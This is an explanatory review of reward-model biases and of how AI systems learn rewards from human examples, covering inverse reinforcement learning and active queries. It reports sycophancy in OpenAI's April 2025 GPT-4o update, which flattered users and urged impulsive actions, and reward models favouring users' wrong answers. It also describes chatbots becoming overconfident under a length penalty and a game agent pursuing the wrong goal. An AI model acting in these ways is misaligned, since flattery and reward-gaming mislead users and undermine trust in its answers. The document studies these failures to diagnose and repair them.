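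Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected for it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art, on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer and two versions of a right one, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older reward model preferred the right answer to the wrong one far more often when the right answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove this bias, did worse when the right answer was long. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer mathematical answers.

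Other biases have persisted in the usual direction. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt to the right answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. They also took questions where a reward model had scored the right answer highest, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then gave the user's answer a higher score in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

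### The April 2025 sycophancy rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these signals affect how the chatbot behaves. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others had each looked beneficial separately but had together weakened the main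 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This case does involve human judgements. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but the user may not yet know whether the advice was good. The evidence that the ratings caused the problem is limited. OpenAI reports that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift, but it gives no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

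Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on prepared datasets. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so the trial probably had the same blind spot. Some expert testers, though, felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

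Training can also make a chatbot agree more often with a user's false belief even when the reward scores corrections higher on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that agreement increases on a given prompt exactly when the average of exp(reward/λ) is higher among the answers that agree than among those that correct the user. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers correct the user, and all of these score 1. Of the half that agree, nine in ten score 0 and one in ten scores 3, for an average of 0.3. With λ = 2, training reduces agreement from 50 to 45 per cent, but with λ = 0.5 it raises agreement to 85 per cent, because the few agreeable answers that score 3 become much more common. If the original chatbot never agreed with the false belief, training would have no agreement to amplify. In the paper's computational experiments, the reward favoured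 agreement on a sizeable minority of prompts.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful habit that was harder to anticipate. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in ChatGPT's other responses.

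OpenAI had used a separate reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. To check it, the company compared answers from the model's training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage, so rewriting answers to change only the creature words would have given stronger evidence.

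The habit then spread to other settings. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit may have spread partly because developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

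OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant.

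OpenAI's account is good evidence that a reward can favour an irrelevant trait and that the resulting habit can spread to settings where the reward doesn't apply. But it doesn't show whether narrow examples from human teachers caused the bias, because it leaves open whether the Nerdy reward came from people's comparisons, from a language model that graded answers against a description, or from something else.

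### Counterfactual pairs

The rewritten pairs that researchers use to measure a bias can also help remove it. If two answers are equally good and differ in only one trait, quality cancels out, so the difference in their scores is the reward model's weight on that trait times the change in the trait. Labelling the pair a tie pushes the weight towards zero. Labelling the answer with more of the trait as worse pushes the weight below zero, which is correct only if people dislike the trait itself.

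Bharadwaj and colleagues used a variant of this. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the trait, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. This gave them between 500 and 1,000 new comparisons for each trait, all with the trait on the losing side, which offsets its association with winning answers elsewhere in the data. They then trained the reward models further on the new comparisons. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

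| Trait | How often the models chose the version with more of it | How often the models disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

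The method clearly brought the models' preferences closer to people's on vagueness and jargon. On length, it reduced the bias without clearly improving agreement on individual pairs. The models hadn't favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so there was no excess to remove. Their accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, so their results don't show how a chatbot trained on the repaired models would behave.

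### Naming what makes an answer good

To make these pairs, someone has to know which trait to add. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to avoid this requirement with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. The better version in each pair is labeled as preferred, which teaches the reward model to respond to those qualities.

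A second kind of pair teaches the reward model what to ignore. Crome takes two answers, attaches the same unrelated question to both and labels them a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so differences in length, layout or tone shouldn't affect the score, and nobody has to list those differences.

With one base model, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained with Crome scored 85.5 per cent on a standard benchmark, compared with 79.1 for ordinary training and 83.5 for an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. But on the benchmark's hardest chat questions it scored 65.8 per cent, below the earlier method's 69.2. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly was more robust than its rivals to 21 of 23 kinds of change that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or irrelevant additions.

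The theory behind Crome assumes that rewrites are perfect and that improving a good quality never changes a spurious trait. Length breaks the second assumption because a more complete answer is usually longer. Preferring the improved answer then brings back the original correlation between length and preference. The tie pairs are meant to counter this, and every version of Crome with some kind of tie pair did better than the version without any.

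But those ties don't force a reward model to ignore length, because it could give every irrelevant answer the same low score and still favour longer answers among the relevant ones. The results on reworded answers suggest that the models learned something more useful than that, but they don't rule it out for length. Crome also depends on the language model's list of qualities. If the list leaves out something people value, the reward model won't learn it from the new pairs.

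### Repairs that overshoot or move the bias

Even when developers know which trait to correct, they can easily overcorrect. Length, for example, really is related to quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a test that reweighted the training comparisons by length alone. On hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, the reward model's accuracy rose from 42 to 72 per cent. On easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, it fell from 87.6 to 46.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. This was a single run, but the drop is very large.

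Fein and colleagues corrected the reward model by changing its internal activity. They compared that activity on long and short versions of the same answers, averaged the differences, and removed the resulting component whenever the model scored a new answer. Among answers to the same mathematics problem, the average correlation between length and score fell in magnitude from 0.076 to 0.007. A similar correction reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users' wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with their correct ones or had other drawbacks.

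Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each word-like unit, or token, in an answer. They compared the heaviest penalty with no penalty, using four training runs for each:

| Measure | No length penalty | Heaviest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
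| Average confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty controlled length as intended, but the chatbot became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already favour confident answers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed the problem. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy on open-ended questions stayed at the original chatbot's level, which suggests the penalty was the cause.

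They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a repair succeeded or instead moved the bias to another trait or overshot, even if the tester knows the true reward. In the proof, the reward model, the repair and the test answers stay the same and only the starting chatbot varies, yet the repair helps some chatbots and harms others. None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a move to another trait. Twelve did improve the trained chatbot, but their developers hadn't reported what happened to its other traits.

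### Traits nobody has named

OpenAI first counted mentions of goblins because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics. Nobody would have listed goblins as a likely bias beforehand. Sycophancy was already a known bias, and OpenAI had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, but still hadn't included it in its release tests.

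Some researchers now use programs to suggest possible biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and proposed six, including biases towards needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training based on such suggestions improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. Someone still has to decide which suggestions are faults. One of the six was a preference for uncertainty expressed in numbers, which can be padding but can also be an honest answer. Fein and colleagues, by contrast, were trying to stop reward models from penalising expressions of doubt.

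*UNMASK* (2026) searches comparison data for surface patterns that predict the preferred answer. Without being told what to look for, it found the known biases towards certain lengths and formats, and a strong association between apologetic refusals and the preferred answer in questions about safety. It also tested 95 candidate patterns in a set of comparisons about following precise instructions, and none was statistically significant. The set may have no such bias, or it may have one that the method's patterns can't describe.

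## Which kinds of diversity in the examples help

However many trips it had from the old building, the delivery robot could not learn how to divide the penalty between minutes and carpet. It would learn more from a single trip on which the quicker route had more carpet.

### A choice that separates time from carpet

Suppose the teacher has to choose between two routes, and the quicker one takes 2 minutes less but crosses 3 more units of carpet. With β = 1, the exponential model gives

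P(teacher takes the quicker route) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2a − 3b)))

If only time matters (a = 1, b = 0), this probability is 0.881. If only carpet matters (a = 0, b = 1), it is 0.047. So if she takes the quicker route, that one choice favours the time hypothesis by about 18.6 to 1. The earlier choices favour neither hypothesis, no matter how many there are, because each is equally probable under both.

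The robot faced this same trade-off in the new building and chose the wrong corridor because it had learned a carpet weight of 0.5. If it saw the teacher take the quicker route just once, that estimate would fall to about −0.06, and the robot would choose the correct corridor.

A single choice can also mislead the robot. A teacher who cares only about time takes the slower route 12 per cent of the time, and the robot would then treat her slip as 8 to 1 evidence that only carpet matters. Intermediate weights are also harder to rule out. A teacher with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 would take the quicker route 38 per cent of the time, so seeing the teacher take it favours the true weights over the even split by only 2.3 to 1. Reaching 100 to 1 takes eight or nine such choices on average.

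### The spanning condition

Choices in the old building depended only on a + b, and choices in the new one depend on 2a − 3b. With both kinds of choice, the robot has two equations for two unknown weights.

In general, the feature differences across the examples must span every direction in which the weights could differ. This means that no non-zero vector v satisfies v·δ = 0 for every example, where δ is the difference in features between the example's two options. If such a vector exists, the learner can add any multiple of it to the weights and fit the examples exactly as well. In the old building, v = (1, −1) is such a vector.

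Examples can vary widely and still fail this test. The table compares several kinds of choice for a teacher who cares only about time. The last column shows how many choices it takes for the evidence against the carpet hypothesis to reach 100 to 1, assuming it accumulates at its average rate.

| Route B compared with route A | Chance of A if only time matters | Chance of A if only carpet matters | Choices needed |
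|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes longer, 2 units more | 0.881 | 0.881 | No number is enough |
| 5 minutes longer, 5 units more | 0.993 | 0.993 | No number is enough |
| 2 minutes longer, 2.2 units more | 0.881 | 0.900 | About 2,300 |
| Equally long, 3 units more | 0.500 | 0.953 | 5 or 6 |
| 2 minutes longer, 3 units less | 0.881 | 0.047 | 2 |

Longer trips add variety that doesn't help here, and trips to other floors with the same layout wouldn't help either. The third row satisfies the spanning condition when combined with the first, but only barely, and the learner needs over a thousand times as many choices as in the last row.

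Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score how diverse the behaviours available in an environment are. They list the feature totals of every behaviour, subtract the average, and measure how much the behaviours vary in the direction where they vary least. They call this score the spread. If the behaviours don't vary at all in some direction, the spread is zero and the learner can never recover the weights along that direction. Otherwise, their bound on the error in the weights is inversely proportional to the spread. The bound gets worse as the list grows, so they suggest calculating it from a small set of behaviours that is as diverse as possible.

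### Waiting for a rare case

If separating cases come up in ordinary work, the teacher doesn't have to plan them, but they may be rare. If they arise in 1 per cent of situations, the chance that n random examples contain none is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. The robot therefore needs 299 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If they arise in one situation in a thousand, it needs 2,995.

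These figures are for one pair of features. If the robot has ten pairs to separate, and each requires its own independent event that occurs on 1 per cent of trips, it needs about 525 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing all ten events at least once. Seeing each event once may not be enough, because ruling out the even split takes eight or nine choices. Those would take 800 to 900 random trips on average, but a teacher who knew what to show could demonstrate them in a morning.

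### Several environments

A teacher can also add variety by giving examples in a different environment. Cao and colleagues proved that examples from two sufficiently different environments can determine a reward that examples from only one would leave ambiguous. Researchers had earlier studied how many environments a learner would need if it could design them.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will and watch an optimal agent act in each version. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament, pairing off states and letting the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. Next, the experimenter lets the agent either stay in a state or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and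 to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α after each choice to narrow in on the state's value.

All the states go through each stage at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. About 21 environments are enough to learn the rewards of 100 states to within one hundredth of the reward's range. Finding the best state takes 7, finding the worst takes 7, and the gambles take 7. Nobody can rebuild an office 21 times with corridors that lead to random places, so the result is mainly a proof that the ambiguity comes from the choice of environments.

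In Amin and Singh's more realistic test on mazes, the experimenter could only add or remove walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. An agent that walks straight to the best square may pass a smaller reward without showing that it values that reward too. A new wall can make the best square so far away that the agent settles for the smaller reward, which shows how it compares the two.

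Amin and Singh compared mazes drawn at random with mazes picked by a greedy rule. The rule looked at ten random candidates each time and chose the one that would rule out the most rewards in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The best result from a single maze was above 5. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, and Amin and Singh suggest that they had already learned all they could from typical mazes. The greedy rule's candidates came from the same distribution as one of the random methods, so selection made the difference. However, the demonstrations came from a computed optimal agent, and a person might not adapt as reliably to 25 different mazes. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the same idea for experts who act in a sequence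 of environments that the learner chooses.

In most workplaces, neither the teacher nor the learner chooses what comes next. Amin and colleagues therefore also study tasks that arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. The learner proposes a behaviour for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The learner keeps a region of possible weights in the shape of an ellipsoid and acts on the weights at its centre. Each demonstration rules out at least half of that region, and the learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With d features, it makes at most

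2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, no matter how many tasks it faces. On the paper's scale, with ε = 0.1, that is 48 mistakes for two features and about 1,060 for ten.

This bound limits mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the true weights. If every task came from the old building, the delivery robot would soon stop making mistakes without having learned whether carpet matters. Its next correction would come in the new building, after it had taken the wrong corridor, and only if somebody noticed.

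### When another environment adds nothing

Cao and colleagues' condition for two environments is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent one that a computer can check directly. Their method builds a matrix from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors. With S states, the behavior of two experts who share a reward determines that reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2S − 1. For the building with 100 junctions, the rank must be 199. The matrix doesn't depend on what the experts do, so a developer who knows the two buildings can check whether the buildings differ enough before anyone gives a demonstration.

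Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough whenever the state includes something that changes independently of the agent and everything else, such as the weather or a market price. Suppose the teacher gets 5 points whenever it rains. She can't cause or prevent rain, so the 5 points never affect her choices in any building.

The missing information may not matter, though, if the robot can't affect the rain either. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind could push the agent off course. Observing four experts under different wind patterns didn't determine the reward, but any reward that fitted all four produced optimal behaviour under other wind patterns. Observing a fifth expert added nothing. In general, a reward learned in some environments carries over to a new one exactly when watching an expert there would give the learner no more information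 about the reward. Watching the teacher in the new building would give the delivery robot a great deal more information, so the examples from the old building weren't enough.

A list of features can reduce how much variety the learner needs. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the behavior of two experts wasn't enough to determine the full reward. It was enough to determine the reward exactly once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features. But their theorem for features assumes that no combination of them is zero in every state and action. Minutes and carpet violate this assumption if they always rise together, so the theorem doesn't apply to the robot's problem.

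### Choosing a small set of demonstrations

If well-chosen examples are worth so much more than random ones, how few would be enough? Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for a teacher who never makes mistakes and already knows the true weights. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, works as follows:

1. Compute the best policy under the true reward, and the feature totals that would follow from each action in each state.
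2. For every state, compare the best action with each alternative. Each comparison gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy for the best action to be best.
3. Remove the inequalities that follow from others.
4. Generate possible demonstrations from each starting state, and list the remaining inequalities that each one reveals.
5. Pick the demonstration that reveals the most inequalities, then the one that reveals the most of those still missing, and continue until none are missing.

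Suppose the delivery teacher's building has four kinds of choice, and she always takes the quicker route:

| Choice | The quicker route's advantage | Its carpet, compared with the slower route | Inequality | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 minutes | 2 units less | b ≥ −a | Yes |
| B | 2 minutes | 1 unit less | b ≥ −2a | No, it follows from A and D |
| C | 2 minutes | 3 units more | b ≤ 0.67a | No, it follows from A and D |
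| D | 1 minute | 4 units more | b ≤ 0.25a | Yes |

Step 3 leaves only A and D. If one delivery round includes both choices, the algorithm picks that round and stops. Otherwise, it needs two demonstrations. With two weights, it never needs more than two, however large the building, because two inequalities are always enough to define the acceptable range.

In 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features, the algorithm selected 17 single-step demonstrations on average. A learner trained on them chose a wrong action in 0.7 per cent of states. The earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes selects demonstrations by estimating how much they shrink the set of possible weights. Even its most accurate and slowest version stopped at about 8 demonstrations, and a learner trained on those got 19 per cent of actions wrong.

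The selected set may not be the smallest possible. Brown and Niekum state a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, but that figure normally applies to covering as much as possible with a fixed number of sets. When the goal is to cover everything with as few sets as possible, greedy selection usually comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves a bound of this kind for a learner that copies actions, and shows that finding the minimum is computationally hard.

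A more practical limitation is that the demonstrations guarantee good behaviour only in the building where the teacher gives them. A carpet weight of 0.2 satisfies every inequality in the table, but in another building, where the quicker route saves 1 minute and crosses 10 more units of carpet, a robot with that weight would take the slower route. The algorithm also can't find a teacher's blind spot, because someone must supply the true weights and the full list of features before it starts. It is useful as a benchmark and for advising teachers, who could learn from it that choice D is worth showing and choice B isn't.

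Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes its teacher has picked informative examples. It gives less credence to a reward if a good teacher with that reward would have shown different examples. In a simulated ball-sorting task where the algorithm picked the demonstrations, this learner did better than a standard Bayesian one. The same assumption could mislead the learner if the teacher has a blind spot, because it would treat examples she overlooked as ones she had judged not worth showing.

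### Looking for what several teachers have in common

People take different routes for personal reasons, and a learner might use these differences to work out which features belong to the task. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep each teacher's demonstrations separate and look for one set of reward weights that fits them all. They argue that pooling the demonstrations can create spurious preferences, because the learner may mistake the habits of whoever contributed most for part of the task.

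The learner still fits the average features of all the demonstrations together, but Ovinnikov and colleagues add a penalty for each teacher:

penalty = λ × ‖average features in this teacher's demonstrations − average features the model predicts‖²

Suppose two teachers contribute equally, and both take ten minutes on average, but one crosses 2 units of carpet and the other 8. A model that predicts ten minutes and 5 units matches the pooled average perfectly. The penalty is still 9λ for each teacher, all of it from carpet, because each is 3 units away from the prediction. In this method a neural network computes the features, so the network can reduce the penalty by shrinking the carpet feature. Halving the feature cuts the penalty to a quarter. Keeping the time feature adds no penalty, because both teachers match the predicted time.

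They first tried this on a small grid where three groups of simulated experts, very unequal in size, took different paths to the same corner. The learned reward mostly followed the experts' paths without the penalty and pointed more generally towards the goal with it, although the evidence for this is a visual comparison of reward maps.

The larger test used five simulated walking and running robots, with ten demonstrations for each. The researchers learned a reward, changed the mass of the robot's body, and trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. The table shows the average true reward with one of the three learning algorithms they tested:

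| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across all three algorithms, the invariance penalty had the highest average in 14 of 15 comparisons. But the smoothness penalty, which only stops the reward from changing too sharply and ignores who gave which demonstration, produced most of the gain for the walker, the hopper and the half-cheetah. The results also varied widely between runs, and the researchers tuned the penalty's strength separately for each robot based on performance. They say the method's main limitation is its dependence on this tuning.

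The test is weak evidence about human teachers, because the variety in these demonstrations came from adding random noise to the actions of trained policies. The penalty also wouldn't help with the carpet, because the method can only remove a correlation that differs between teachers. If all the teachers work in the old building, a reward that splits the weight evenly predicts both the minutes and the carpet correctly for every teacher, so the penalty is zero.

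### Variety against quantity

In a related 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues directly varied the share of separating cases. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin in testing, the agent often ran past it to the end. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels, and agents trained with a larger share of these levels ignored the coin less often. This is only an analogy for the carpet problem, because the reward was correct throughout and the policy had learned the wrong goal. A game-playing agent also gets far more practice with its rare cases than a robot that depends on a person's demonstrations.

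The 2025 and 2026 evidence on learned rewards also suggests that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. Ten times as many comparisons barely helped the standard methods in Hwang and colleagues' cube experiments, while Bharadwaj and colleagues shifted reward models' preferences on several traits with at most 1,000 rewritten answers per trait. Larger datasets did help in some of Tien and colleagues' tasks, and a learner needs repeated examples to average out a teacher's slips. Amin and Singh's maze experiments isolate the effect of choice more cleanly, because every method saw the same number of mazes and only the choice of mazes differed.

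### Teachers who want different things

The theorems about several experts assume that all of them share one reward. People often don't. Suppose half the trips come from the original teacher, with a = 1 and b = 0, and half from a colleague who dislikes carpet as much as delay, with a = 1 and b = 1. The robot sees many choices of the old kind and many of the separating kind:

| Choice | Teacher takes the quicker route | Colleague takes the quicker route | Pooled |
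|---|---|---|---|
| Slower route has 2 units more carpet | 88% | 98% | 93% |
| Slower route has 3 units less carpet | 88% | 27% | 57% |

The slower route takes 2 minutes longer in both rows. A learner that assumes a single teacher can match the pooled figures exactly with a = 0.84 and b = 0.46. These weights describe neither person, but the exact fit gives no sign of the mistake. A third kind of choice might expose it, because one pair of weights would then have to match three percentages.

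Keeping the two people's data separate avoids this, but somebody still has to decide what the robot should do. The invariance penalty would push the learner to drop carpet as a feature because the two people disagree about it. That suits the teacher but ignores something her colleague cares about. Disagreement about a feature doesn't by itself show whether the feature is irrelevant to the task or important to only some people.

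### Noise and features nobody has thought of

Unusual examples may also be worse examples, because a teacher in an unfamiliar building doesn't know the routes and makes more mistakes. If her β drops from 1 to 0.3, she takes the quicker route in the separating case only 65 per cent of the time, and the robot needs eight or nine of her choices to get as much evidence as one careful choice would give. Her choices there are still more useful than any number of careful choices in the old building, provided the robot knows that she now makes a mistake on 35 per cent of them.

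Varying a feature that nobody has thought of, such as the wet floors, is harder. But the delivery teacher can vary other things, such as the time of day, without knowing why they might matter. If the corridors are wet for one hour of a ten-hour working day, 29 demonstrations spread at random over the day, instead of all in the afternoon, give a 95 per cent chance that at least one takes place while the floors are wet.

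This works only for conditions the random schedule can reach, and random variation can stop adding new information, as it did in the mazes. The robot must also be able to detect what changed, or more trips at that hour will only add choices it can't explain correctly.

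## Asking the teacher about what the examples left open

Varying the conditions at random helps a teacher cover gaps she can't see, but the learner can sometimes work out where a gap is. After 10,000 trips in the old building, the delivery robot has estimated a + b to two decimal places but has learned nothing about a − b. It could choose a question whose answer depends on a − b and ask the teacher. Researchers call this an active query.

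### What a question is worth

The usual measure of a question's value is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. This is the amount by which the learner expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. Entropy, written H, expresses the uncertainty in bits. With two hypotheses, of probability p and 1 − p,

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when the hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The value of a question is then

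I = H(weights) − average of H(weights, given the answer)

Suppose the robot considers two equally likely hypotheses, that only time matters or that only carpet matters, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. It could ask the teacher to choose between two routes, one of which is 2 minutes quicker but crosses 3 more units of carpet. If she prefers the quicker route, the probability that only time matters rises to 95 per cent, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. If she prefers the slower one, the probability that only carpet matters rises to 89 per cent, which leaves 0.50 bits. The robot assigns these answers probabilities of 46 and 54 per cent, so it expects the question to reduce its uncertainty by 0.60 bits on average, to 0.40.

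If the slower route instead has 2 more units of carpet, both hypotheses give her answer the same probability. The robot learns nothing from asking, because its belief stays at 50 per cent whatever she replies.

The same quantity has a second form, which makes it easier to see what a good question looks like:

I = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the weights)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the teacher will answer. The second is how unpredictable her answer would be even to someone who knew her weights. For the carpet example with β = 1, in bits:

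| Difference between the two routes | Robot's uncertainty about the answer | Teacher's own unpredictability | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 minutes and 2 units, in the same direction | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 12 seconds against 0.3 units | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 units, with equal times | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 minutes against 3 units | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
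| 6 minutes against 9 units | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The routes differ by twelve seconds and 0.3 units of carpet, so the question trades time against carpet, as it should, but the routes are so alike that her answer would be mostly noise.

A learner can only choose among the questions it can ask. Every pair of routes in the old building belongs in the second row of the table, so no method of choosing among those pairs would help. The robot would have to show the teacher routes from somewhere else, or routes it had drawn itself.

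### From hard questions to easy ones

In 2009, Lopes, Melo and Montesano applied active learning to inverse reinforcement learning. Their learner asked the expert to demonstrate an action in the state where its prediction of the expert's action was least certain. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues used comparisons between pairs of trajectories instead. Their robot chose the comparison with the largest expected reduction in the volume of possible reward weights, a criterion known as volume removal.

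In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found that volume removal favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict, without accounting for whether the person can answer them. They proved that a question comparing two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. They think the method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tends to settle on more useful ones that score slightly lower.

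Even when the options aren't identical, they may be too close to tell apart. If a robot knows only that a person's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal can lead it to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. The question splits the range in half, but nobody could answer it reliably. Mutual information subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's, so it favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person finds easy to give.

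*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two criteria with simulated users and with people. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method. It reports that choosing questions by mutual information led to faster learning in all cases and fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

Choosing the best sequence of questions is computationally hard, so the robot picks the best single question, hears the answer and uses it to pick the next. Bıyık and colleagues prove that 30 questions chosen this way give at least 95 per cent as much information as the best possible sequence of 10.

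They also derive a rule for when to stop. Each question carries a penalty, for the teacher's time for example, measured in bits like the information it provides. The robot should stop once no available question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. If the teacher prefers the quicker route, asking her the 2-minutes-against-3-units question again is expected to provide 0.12 bits. After a second such answer, asking it once more is expected to provide only 0.008 bits. A robot that set the penalty at 0.05 bits would therefore stop after two questions. It would need to ask more if it also allowed for intermediate weights.

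### Finding what the teacher neglected

All this works only if the learner's uncertainty reflects what the examples left open. A learner that assumes the same β for every feature can become 97 per cent sure that a distracted teacher doesn't care about the laptop. It then calculates that only 0.19 bits of uncertainty are left, so it expects no question about the laptop to give it more information than that, and it will probably ask about something else.

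Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, the method Merker and colleagues developed for their coffee-carrying robot, looks for neglected features in the demonstrations themselves. It assumes that a feature people control carefully varies little from one demonstration to the next, while a feature they neglect varies a lot. The method has six steps:

1. Calculate how much each feature varies across the first set of demonstrations.
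2. Work out how much variation to expect. The researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of the features, and record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator attends to it and when the demonstrator ignores it. These are the reference distributions.
3. Remove irrelevant features. People don't control the cup's distance from a fork, so it varies widely, but a question about it would waste their time. A language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) judges which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task.
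4. Calculate the probability of every possible set of neglected features, and pick the most probable set. Four features have 16 possible sets and eight have 256, which is another reason to remove the irrelevant ones.
5. Name the neglected feature to the teacher, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and ask for new demonstrations that focus on it.
6. Learn one reward from both sets of demonstrations, but trust them on different features. For the first set, the learner uses a low β for the laptop and a high β for everything else. For the new set it does the reverse.

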